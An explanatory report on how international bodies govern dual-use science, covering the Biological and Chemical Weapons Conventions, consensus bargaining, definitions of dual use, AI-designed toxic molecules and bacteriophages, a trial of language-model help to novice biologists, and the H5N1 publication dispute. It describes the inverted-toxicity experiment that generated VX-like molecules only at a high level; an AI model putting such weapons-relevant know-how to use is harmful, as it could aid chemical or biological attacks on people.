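# Dual-Use Science and Diplomacy: How International Bodies Govern AI and Biotechnology with Military Potential

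## Science diplomacy and the bodies that practise it

A government that pays for research in biology, chemistry or computing has to decide how much of it to share with governments it does not trust. A fermenter, a virus sample or a trained AI model can serve a vaccine laboratory in one country and a weapons programme in another, which specialists call dual use. A government that shares freely may arm a rival, but if it refuses, it may keep medicines and industrial skills from countries that want them for ordinary reasons, and it learns less about what their scientists are doing. States handle this problem and others like it through science diplomacy, which means using scientific advice and cooperation in their relations with one another and using diplomacy to make scientific cooperation possible.

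The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, published *New frontiers in science diplomacy* in 2010 after a joint meeting with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The report made the term "science diplomacy" popular and divided it into three activities. *Science in diplomacy* is scientific advice to the people who make foreign policy, such as the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Diplomacy for science* is negotiation that makes joint research possible, such as the agreement governments had to reach before the ITER fusion reactor could be built. *Science for diplomacy* is joint research that states undertake partly to improve their relations. The usual example is SESAME, a research facility in Jordan whose founding members include Israel and Iran.

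In 2010 the Royal Society wrote hopefully about science diplomacy. It pointed to the Cold War, when American and Soviet academies ran parallel committees on arms control, and repeated the claim that these contacts prepared the ground for talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. It also said that scientific values "are the same the world over".

In *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), the Royal Society and the AAAS replaced the three activities of their 2010 framework with two broader headings. People had confused the three similar labels, and many projects fell under more than one. Critics had also called the idea naive, or something rich countries imposed on poor ones. The more important reason was that states had begun to fight over science itself. The United States and China had renewed their science agreement but left out AI and semiconductors, and CERN, the European particle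 physics laboratory, had ended its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2010 the societies had mentioned dual use only briefly, as an obstacle for scientists to overcome, but in 2025 they wrote that some of these barriers deserve respect. They also covered large technology companies, which now hold talks with foreign governments without diplomats present.

The new headings are "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science". The second covers visas and joint funding, but also sanctions and limits on visiting scholars, so a state that withholds research is practising science diplomacy just as much as a state that shares it. This makes the new scheme far better suited to dual use than the 2010 one. However, it is hard to think of any contact between scientists and diplomats that the two headings would exclude, and the same paper criticises people for stretching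 the term too far. Specialists also still use the older labels. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) sorts its proposals under them and adds a fourth from a European framework, "diplomacy in science", for the diplomatic skill that researchers themselves now need.

### Four kinds of body

The international bodies that deal with dual-use science differ mostly in whether they have their own staff and whether their decisions bind governments.

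Some treaties set up an organisation to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 members declare any stockpiles and the relevant parts of their chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations. By 2023 the members had destroyed every declared stockpile. A board of outside scientists advises the OPCW's director-general.

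The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and has been in force since 1975 (Mackby and Katakam, 2023, *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*). Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological or toxin weapons. In return, Article X promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The convention has no organisation to run it and no inspectorate to check compliance. Members hold a review conference about every five years and shorter meetings in between, with the help of a small office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit.

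This is why people often call the BWC weak. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of session reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, accepts the description but adds that biological weapons never became as widespread as commentators feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after it joined, and other states may have had their own military reasons to avoid such weapons.

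The UN General Assembly can also create an expert panel by resolution, without a treaty. It did so in 2025 with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence on civil uses of the technology. Because the Assembly can decide by majority vote, a single government cannot block such a panel, but governments do not have to act on its findings.

The last group of bodies is wholly or partly outside governments. The Royal Society lists the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national academies, among several non-governmental advisers. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) belongs to the United Nations but does independent research. In September 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) described dialogues that the institute had convened on scientific advice and practical tools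 for the treaty. Its staff also argue their own positions. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) calls for new measures to cover threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as risks from AI. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that Swiss authorities helped to set up, asks researchers what science may make possible in 5, 10 and 25 years. GESDA's *Science Lens* justifies such forecasts by arguing that governments that wait for a technology to arrive tend to write rules around whatever already exists.

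| Body | Advice | Convening | Norms | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Standing scientific board | Regular meetings of members | Binding decisions under the treaty | Yes |
| BWC meetings | National experts; no standing board | Annual meetings and review conferences | Shared understandings and recommendations | No |
| General Assembly panel | Reports on evidence | Feeds debate among governments | None of its own | No |
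| Academies, UNIDIR, GESDA | Studies and forecasts | Informal talks, often with scientists and companies | Voluntary codes and proposals | No |

Licensing is not in the table because national governments handle it themselves. An international body can debate whether a shipment of laboratory equipment should go ahead, but the exporting state decides whether to grant the licence.

Even convening, apparently the weakest of these powers, can change what governments do. Saric and colleagues describe a workshop that Kenya and Switzerland held in 2024. With technical help from Switzerland and South Africa, Kenya for the first time involved scientists and laboratory managers from 37 institutions in preparing its return under the BWC's confidence-building measures, the annual forms in which members report on laboratories and related activities. Saric and colleagues helped to organise the workshop,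 so their account is not independent. A fuller return is still useful to other states, which have few other official sources of information because the treaty has no inspectors.

### Bargaining under the consensus rule

BWC members adopt a decision only if no participating state objects. Nobody has to vote in favour, and silence is enough.

The last day of the 2022 review conference shows how one delegation's objection can block a text. According to CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), the president, Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, asked whether delegations could accept a draft declaration that reviewed the treaty article by article. No one spoke for many minutes, and then Russia said it could not agree. The sitting lasted 14 minutes. By the afternoon the declaration was removed from the text, after three weeks of work by 137 delegations. Guthrie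 calls the two usual ways around such objections "consensus by deletion", in which negotiators cut what someone opposes, and "consensus by deferral", in which they leave it to a later meeting.

Delegates approve a draft one paragraph at a time *ad referendum*, which means provisionally, on the assumption that the whole document will pass. If it fails, as CBW Events explains, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted. A delegation can therefore agree to almost everything at no risk and withhold approval from the one paragraph it cares about, so a draft that is nearly all agreed may be no closer to adoption than one that is half agreed.

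The rule also links subjects, because a state that wants scientific review of new biotechnology needs the agreement of a state that wants easier access to it, and each can hold up the other's request. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the texts on these two subjects would mirror each other, which CBW Events interprets as a sign of how closely delegates link the two politically. A delegation cannot bargain with a concession it has already made, so the last compromises tend to come in the final days, if at all.

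Every member formally has the same veto, but using it well takes people, and many delegations have only one person available most of the time. When the chair split the August talks into parallel small groups, some of the smaller delegations said privately that they could not follow them all. Delegations from more than one political camp have held out. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the same reports show that the United States was the only delegation to oppose an agreed wording on how to choose scientific experts.

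There is still a decent argument for requiring consensus. A treaty without inspectors depends on its members to carry it out, and a government that has lost a vote on a matter of national security may ignore the result. Weaker states have a further reason to like the rule, since a majority cannot impose duties on them. Members of the CWC try for consensus but can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if that fails. In 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister urged OPCW members to return to "a culture of consensus", according to Mehr News Agency's *Chemical arms are unjustifiable under any circumstances*. A state that expects to lose votes has an obvious interest in asking for this, but members who often lose also have less reason to cooperate with the organisation.

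BWC members must also decide whether any new bodies they create will work by consensus, as the present talks do. In August the chair found opinions so far apart that he set the subject aside. If the new bodies do work by consensus, a government that allows one to be created could still hold up its work later.

### The BWC Working Group

During the 1990s, BWC members began to negotiate a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty. The talks collapsed in 2001. UNIDIR's *What's Next?* argues that the treaty's meetings afterwards largely sidelined verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether states keep their obligations.

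The 2022 review conference reopened it. Having failed to agree on a declaration, the delegates did agree to create a Working Group open to all member states. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) gives the group the task of developing "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and lists seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
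- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation, meaning the laws and controls that each state adopts at home
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state that a violation of the treaty has put in danger
- organisation, institutions and finance

The delegates chose two of these for permanent arrangements. A cooperation mechanism would help states obtain peaceful biotechnology, and a science advisory mechanism would review scientific developments and advise members on them. In cautious wording, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" each mechanism, and leaves it to the Working Group to recommend how. So in 2022 the members created neither. They reached consensus by again deferring the decision, but they set a timetable for negotiating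 both.

The timetable gave the group fifteen days of substantive talks a year from 2023 to 2026, and the group was urged to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. It did not finish by then. Guthrie reported in December 2025 that the group would reconvene the following year, and its members moved days they had reserved for August 2026 to an extra session in February. Only the tenth and final session remains. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it for 7–11 December 2026 in Geneva, under Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil. A meeting of member states follows on 14–16 December and is due to set the dates of the next review conference, which must take place by the end of 2027.

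Even if the Working Group succeeded completely in December, it would produce only recommendations. It must adopt its report by consensus. The review conference, or an earlier special conference if members request one, then decides what to do with the report, again by consensus. Meyer told delegates in August that they might need to write some measures so that the 2027 conference could put them into effect at once. Otherwise, a measure that needed further talks might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

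Bencini, who had presided in 2022, warned the same session that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to discuss privately whether to move the work elsewhere, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as the obvious candidate. Scientific advice for investigations of alleged attacks could be organised under the Protocol. But the Protocol contains nothing like Article X, so moving the work there would remove the need to trade one mechanism for the other by dropping the one that states seeking biotechnology have asked for.

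## What makes research dual-use

The term "dual-use" has one meaning in export law, another in the rules for biological research, and a looser one in debates about AI. A virus or a piece of software can therefore fit one meaning and not the others. Delegates who want easier access to biotechnology and delegates who fear its misuse all call it dual-use, but they do not always mean the same thing.

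### Three meanings of the term

Export-control officials use the narrowest meaning of "dual-use". The EU regulation, as summarised on EUR-Lex, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. An annex lists them, from nuclear materials to electronics, computers and lasers, and exporting a listed item from the EU requires an authorisation. A researcher who emails controlled technology to a colleague outside the EU, or carries it there on a laptop, also counts as an exporter.

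An item can be dual-use in this sense even if no one suspects the buyer of bad intentions. For example, an air force may want a civilian navigation system only to land its transport planes safely, and the seller may still need a licence.

Regulators of biological research worry about harm, whether or not an army causes it. Military purpose is a poor guide to harm, since hardly anyone objects to an army storing vaccines, and a lone poisoner has no military purpose. Almost any experiment on a dangerous microbe could teach something to a person who wants to do damage, so American officials singled out a smaller category, "dual-use research of concern". This is roughly research whose results someone could apply directly to cause serious and widespread harm. The usual example is the work that adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals. The US National Research Council had described such experiments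 in 2004 in the Fink Report, and the government wrote the category into policy in 2012. In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced that policy and two later ones with a single policy.

The American government has since dropped the label. In July 2026 it published a new policy to replace the 2024 rules, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. The policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous (ASPR, 2026). It also restricts some research that Americans fund abroad.

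In debates on AI, "dual-use" often means little more than "general-purpose", in the sense that electricity is general-purpose. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. The same model can summarise a contract and explain a failed cell culture, even if its developers planned for neither. This gives regulators less to examine. A licensing office can inspect a shipment and a university committee can review a proposed experiment, but a company training a general model does not know in advance what its users will ask. It can check users or filter their questions, but both measures also hinder people with ordinary reasons for asking.

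### The general purpose criterion

The two weapons treaties define what they ban by its purpose, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. Under Article I of the BWC, reproduced in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members may not hold biological agents or toxins if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Article II of the CWC, as printed by the OPCW, counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the type and quantity fit the purpose.

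Chlorine is an example of a dual-use substance. A water company may keep tonnes of it to disinfect a city's supply, and no treaty prohibits this. The Trench's *When is chlorine a chemical weapon?*, written during the OPCW's investigation of the attack on Douma in Syria, argues that the same substance becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or otherwise to harm people or animals deliberately.

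The CWC permits the use of toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. An army can therefore legally hold a poisonous rocket fuel. Export officials treat such fuel as dual-use, although the OPCW does not consider it a chemical weapon.

Purposes are hard to see from outside, so the wording on types and quantities matters a great deal. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls it the "principle of consistency". A research laboratory can easily justify holding a few milligrams of a toxin, but if it held several kilograms, an inspector could question the amount without first proving intent.

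Banning a list of named substances is not enough, as the history of the Novichok nerve agents shows. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), those governments did not try to add the agents to the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), partly to protect their intelligence sources and partly because a public list would have revealed the new class of nerve agent to other states. Novichoks were therefore still unlisted in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English town of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

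The attack still broke the treaty, because the CWC forbids anyone to use the toxicity of any chemical to harm people. Members agreed in November 2019 to list several groups of these agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after Salisbury. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that the new list still missed a family of Novichoks that a Soviet whistleblower had already described in a book. A chemist can also alter a molecule slightly so that the list doesn't cover it, and no government could ban chlorine without closing much of its chemical industry.

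The CWC uses the general purpose criterion to define what is banned, and three lists, called schedules, to determine which chemicals members must declare and which sites inspectors visit. Novichoks were not on the strictest schedule until June 2020, so a defence laboratory that made them for protective research did not have to report them under that schedule's rules. The BWC also uses the criterion, so its ban is just as broad, but it has no schedules or inspectors, and its members have far fewer ways to find out whether anyone is breaking it.

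*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) argues that the BWC's definition, written in 1972, has aged well because it depends on purpose. It still covers a pathogen designed with AI, since such a pathogen is a biological agent. But the paper also describes problems caused by the definition's breadth. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect on its fields from an aircraft, and BWC members could not agree whether an insect was a biological weapon. Denmark and the Netherlands said that the treaty did not cover insects. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had evidence of American-backed weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the claim as disinformation, but the treaty provided no way to settle the matter by inspection.

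The new American funding policy also moves away from lists. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the older rules relied mainly on named pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent if the research might produce certain dangerous results. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the change on the grounds that no set of lists could cover everything biologists might try. (He writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against such research.)

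The American policy applies a different test from the treaties. It depends on what an experiment might produce, whereas the BWC's test depends on why someone holds an agent. A scientist with a peaceful project can therefore satisfy the BWC and still lose her grant. The difference matters in Geneva because a state could restrict a great deal of research on grounds of risk without accusing anyone of making weapons.

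### Poisons and viruses designed by computer

Two experiments show how these definitions apply to AI. The earlier one began with an invitation to a conference that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosts every two years on scientific developments that might affect the BWC and the CWC. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, to speak at the 2021 meeting about how someone might misuse AI in its field. The company's scientists admitted that they had never thought about it.

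The company used a generative model, software that proposes new molecules, and normally penalized any molecule that looked toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the score they had set. Among them were VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents ever made, and several other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these. The software also generated many new molecules, some of which it predicted were more toxic than VX.

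The team did not make any of the molecules or check whether they could be made, and nobody measured their toxicity. The figure of 40,000 therefore counts molecules that a model predicted would be toxic, and nobody knows how many of those predictions were right. By the team's own account, the new molecules were very different from the compounds used to build the toxicity model, and models of this kind tend to be less reliable for such molecules.

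von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that AI-designed chemical weapons were an "unreasonable spectre" and that the world had enough chemical agents already. He has a point. Someone who wants to poison people can choose from agents that chemists have known for decades, and the difficult part is to make them and spread them without being caught or killed. The experiment is more worrying for the lists. An inspector who checks for scheduled chemicals has no reason to look for a molecule that nobody had thought of before.

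The general purpose criterion would cover such a molecule as soon as someone made it to hurt people. Before then the law is less clear, because Article II of the CWC covers chemicals, munitions and equipment, and a computer file of chemical structures is none of these. The treaty also bans the development of chemical weapons, so a state that ran this software to arm itself would probably be in breach, while a company that ran it to prepare a conference talk would not, even if both produced the same file. The company gave the Swiss organisers the warning they wanted, but it did so by producing the designs it was warning about. Its scientists later remarked that they could delete the molecules but would still know how to generate them again.

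In the second experiment, researchers did build what the software had designed. In September 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. The team used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. These models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. According to CAS, a chemical information service, the team had nearly 300 of the designs synthesised and obtained 16 working viruses.

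A mixture of the new viruses killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus the team had used as a template, which a similar mixture of natural viruses could not do. The result could lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections, but the viruses had worked only in laboratory dishes, and Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* noted at the time that other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper.

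None of the 16 viruses infects people, and the team did not try to show that the method works for viruses that do. The team also relied on the laboratory as much as on the software, since about 19 in 20 designs failed and it could only find out which by testing them. CAS expects the laboratory work to get harder with larger genomes, because the number of designs a team must build and test grows much faster than the computation needed to produce them. Drug Target Review nonetheless reports serious biosafety and biosecurity concerns about the ability to design and synthesise whole genomes.

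The BWC allows work on these viruses because treating infections is a peaceful purpose, and the viruses have no obvious military use. The concern is that someone might one day apply the method to a virus that infects humans or livestock. A committee that considered only this experiment would find a harmless virus and a useful medical goal, and would have little reason to stop it.

American policy restricts biological research mainly when it moves from the computer to the laboratory. As Wain-Hobson reads it, research done entirely on a computer is allowed unless it involves a foreign person or institution "of concern", and the funding ban applies once the work results in an agent that meets the definition of dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) adds that the White House will set up a group of agencies to follow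 the use of AI in biology. Treating computer and laboratory work differently is reasonable as long as most designs fail when somebody builds them. If most of them began to work, a design file would be much more useful to someone planning to misuse it, and the policy would do little to control it.

### How much a language model helps a novice

The people who ran those two experiments were specialists with good equipment. A more common fear is that a chatbot could teach laboratory skills to someone who has none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models outscore experts on written tests about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. But written tests do not show whether a model would help a beginner get further in the laboratory.

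To find out, they recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The volunteers received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use a chatbot. They had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

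The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The other results slightly favor the chatbots. In cell culture, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with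 anything from a slight hindrance to a large improvement, but it is unlikely that chatbots tripled the chance of success on a typical task.

The volunteers' experience helps explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a beginner cannot easily spot. By the end, the chatbot group thought less of the chatbots than they had near the start, while the other group had become more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

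This result is only weakly reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish the central tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It therefore cannot rule out an effect that would matter a great deal for security. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real misuser would have to obtain the equipment and materials, which might be harder than anything in the trial, and join the separate steps together. But a real misuser might also be more determined than an undergraduate paid by the hour, and could take longer than eight weeks.

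The trial also used models from mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added in August. They ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the weak result. But developers have since released stronger models, and the paper reporting the trial warns against using its figures to estimate the worst that newer systems could do.

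Most of the evidence on newer models comes from the companies that make them. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of strong results on knowledge tests, and argue that such results may overstate how much a model can help someone at a laboratory bench. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, both for the worry that AI could spread risky laboratory skills and for the point that few studies have tested whether models that score well help people in a real laboratory.

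Outsiders have begun to check the companies' reasoning. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and called its review the first of its kind. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article listed in the same digest, Matt Field found that anyone hoping to make a biological weapon with AI still faced many obstacles. One expert told him that without intervention the situation would probably be "much more risky" in a year. That forecast is an informed guess, and a second trial with current models would be better evidence than either the forecast or a company's report.

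AI might allow many more people to do what a trained biologist can already do, or it might allow trained biologists to do things that nobody could do before. Even a very good trial of novices would test only the first possibility. Hong and colleagues suspect that experts gain more from AI because they can recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. The team contrasts its own result with recent projects in which AI did speed up the work of trained researchers. The bacteriophage experiment belongs with those projects and provides very little evidence about amateurs. Nor does the trial show much about what a well-funded state laboratory could do with the same software.

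If AI mainly helps amateurs, much of the remedy lies in national law, and Article IV of the BWC already requires each member to prevent biological weapons work on its own territory. If it mainly helps experts, governments are most likely to benefit, since they employ many of the experts and can pay for the laboratories. The more urgent problem would then be that the BWC has no inspectors to check what governments do.

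### Whether the term is too broad to use

Most toxic chemicals have some peaceful use, most work on pathogens could help someone do harm, and a general language model can assist with nearly anything. Critics of the term "dual use" can fairly say that a label this broad doesn't help officials decide what to check first. Either side in a dispute can also use it to its advantage. A government that wants to refuse a shipment can nearly always call it dual-use, and the country that wanted the shipment can nearly always answer, perhaps just as truthfully, that its purpose is peaceful.

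The broad American policy of 2026 requires universities that take federal money to assess all their life-science research, including projects that nobody considers dangerous. Mondaq reports that breaches can make them ineligible for funding for up to five years. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support. A university that is unsure what the policy allows may well cancel harmless work rather than risk losing years of funding.

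A defender of the term can accept all this and argue that officials should rank dual-use research as well as identify it. The ranking would depend on how much damage the worst realistic misuse could do, how much skill and material it would take, and whether people have a defence against it, such as a vaccine or a reliable detector. The designed bacteriophages would rank near the bottom because they infect only bacteria. A new nerve agent would rank higher because it could kill many people and detectors might miss it, but it would be hard to make and would not spread between people as an infection does. Work that helped a dangerous virus spread easily between people would rank near the top, especially if no vaccine existed. A language model is harder to place because its rank depends on the question and who is asking, which is a reason to assess its particular uses rather than the model as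 a whole.

Bijl and colleagues have proposed a ranking of this sort for the BWC, although they grade laboratories rather than types of research. Assessors would score each site from 1 to 4 on the danger of the agents it holds, how well its managers supervise the work, whether it neglects safety, and how open it is to outsiders. They would then average the scores. A site in the top tier could face a formal investigation even without proof that its owners meant to build a weapon. The advantage is that a government could question a neighbour's laboratory without accusing the neighbour of breaking the treaty.

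Averaging the scores is a weakness, though, because a site that scored 4 for its agents and 1 for everything else would average 1.75 and look safer than a shabby but harmless laboratory that scored 2 throughout. A competent weapons programme might get such a score, since a state can easily arrange good management and paperwork. Bijl and colleagues concede that poorer countries could struggle to meet the standards, and that governments may see the audits as a way to spy on their biotechnology companies. They suggest that the science advisory mechanism could keep the technical benchmarks up to date, but BWC members have not yet agreed to create it.

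## Codes of conduct and limits on publication

Someone has to apply any ranking of dangerous research, but Saric and colleagues note that a large share of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research. Those countries rely mostly on self-restraint by scientists, who agree among themselves which experiments to avoid, what precautions to take and what to leave out of published papers.

Professional societies, academies or meetings of leading researchers usually write codes of conduct. A code binds the people who accept it and, less directly, people who need a grant, a job or space in a journal from them. Breaking a code does not lead to prison. A scientist who breaks one may lose money, colleagues or reputation, but only if the people who control those things find out and object.

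### Asilomar and the fear of accidents

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that used a new technique, recombinant DNA, to join genes from different organisms. One worry was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. Researchers seem to have respected the pause. The following February about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it.

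They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They advised against a few experiments altogether. About sixteen months later, in 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this voluntary advice into rules for the laboratories it funded. Laboratories that ignored the rules could lose their grants.

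It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that the people who ran them mostly knew one another and nearly all relied on public funding, and that hardly any companies had a product to lose.

The organisers kept the agenda to accidents and left out deliberate misuse, although the BWC came into force only a month later. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was expanding its secret weapons programme. Sealed rooms and weakened bacteria help protect the public from accidents, but they do little to stop a researcher who wants to make a weapon, since a weapons laboratory has its own reasons to follow safety rules.

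### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012 centred on deliberate misuse. About 60% of the people known to have caught the virus had died, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Report on technical consultation on H5N1 research issues*, and most had caught it from birds. The true death rate was probably lower, since doctors are more likely to notice severe cases. Two research groups wanted to know whether the virus could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, a joint Japanese and American team. Both produced modified viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans.

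Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011 and then to reporters. The American government had funded both studies, and in October it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of independent experts, to review the two manuscripts. Fouchier had sent his to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, and repeated the request in writing the next day. The journal's editor, Bruce Alberts, gave these dates in a statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*.

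The NIH made the request public on 20 December. The board had no objection to the journals printing the general conclusions, but wanted them to leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. CIDRAP News, in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), called the request unprecedented and reported that officials were working on a way to send the full papers to scientists with a legitimate need for them. The journals could have refused the request.

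Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, defended the request in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, saying, "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous." The molecular biologist Richard Ebright argued in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that it was too late for withholding the details to achieve much, because many flu researchers had already seen the papers. He said governments should put their effort into strict safety and security rules for the laboratories. Both could be right, since Keim was talking about how bad misuse would be and Ebright about whether censorship could still prevent it.

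The World Health Organization (WHO) objected for a different reason. In a statement on 30 December (listed among the official documents of the dispute in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013), it warned that the research could undermine an agreement its members had reached earlier that year. Under that agreement, countries share flu virus samples with foreign laboratories in return for better access to the resulting vaccines and knowledge. Fouchier's virus came from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing samples for a time because it could not count on getting the vaccines made from them. Officials in Washington were now proposing to decide who could read the results, so an Indonesian health official might have had to apply to the United States to learn which mutations to look for in Indonesian chickens.

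On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this work. The WHO brought 22 experts to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They agreed to extend the pause for new laboratory-modified viruses and to publish both papers in full later, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). They also wanted research on H5N1 to continue because it might show how likely the virus was to cause a pandemic, as The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reported.

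The participants were hardly neutral. Fouchier and Kawaoka both attended, as did representatives of the American institute that had funded the studies, and most of the others worked in flu research or public health. Keim and the American officials still opposed full publication. David Fidler, a specialist in international law, told Scientific American that most participants seemed to have rejected the American position and accepted a delay in the hope that the US government would change its mind.

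Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. On 30 March the advisory board reversed itself, voting unanimously for publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Butler and Ledford note in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the government had issued new rules for dual-use research only the day before. Under these rules, agencies had to review the projects they funded, so that officials would notice such work before a finished paper reached a journal. The two papers appeared in full in May and June. In July the WHO published six points of guidance on precautions for laboratories working with modified H5N1, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

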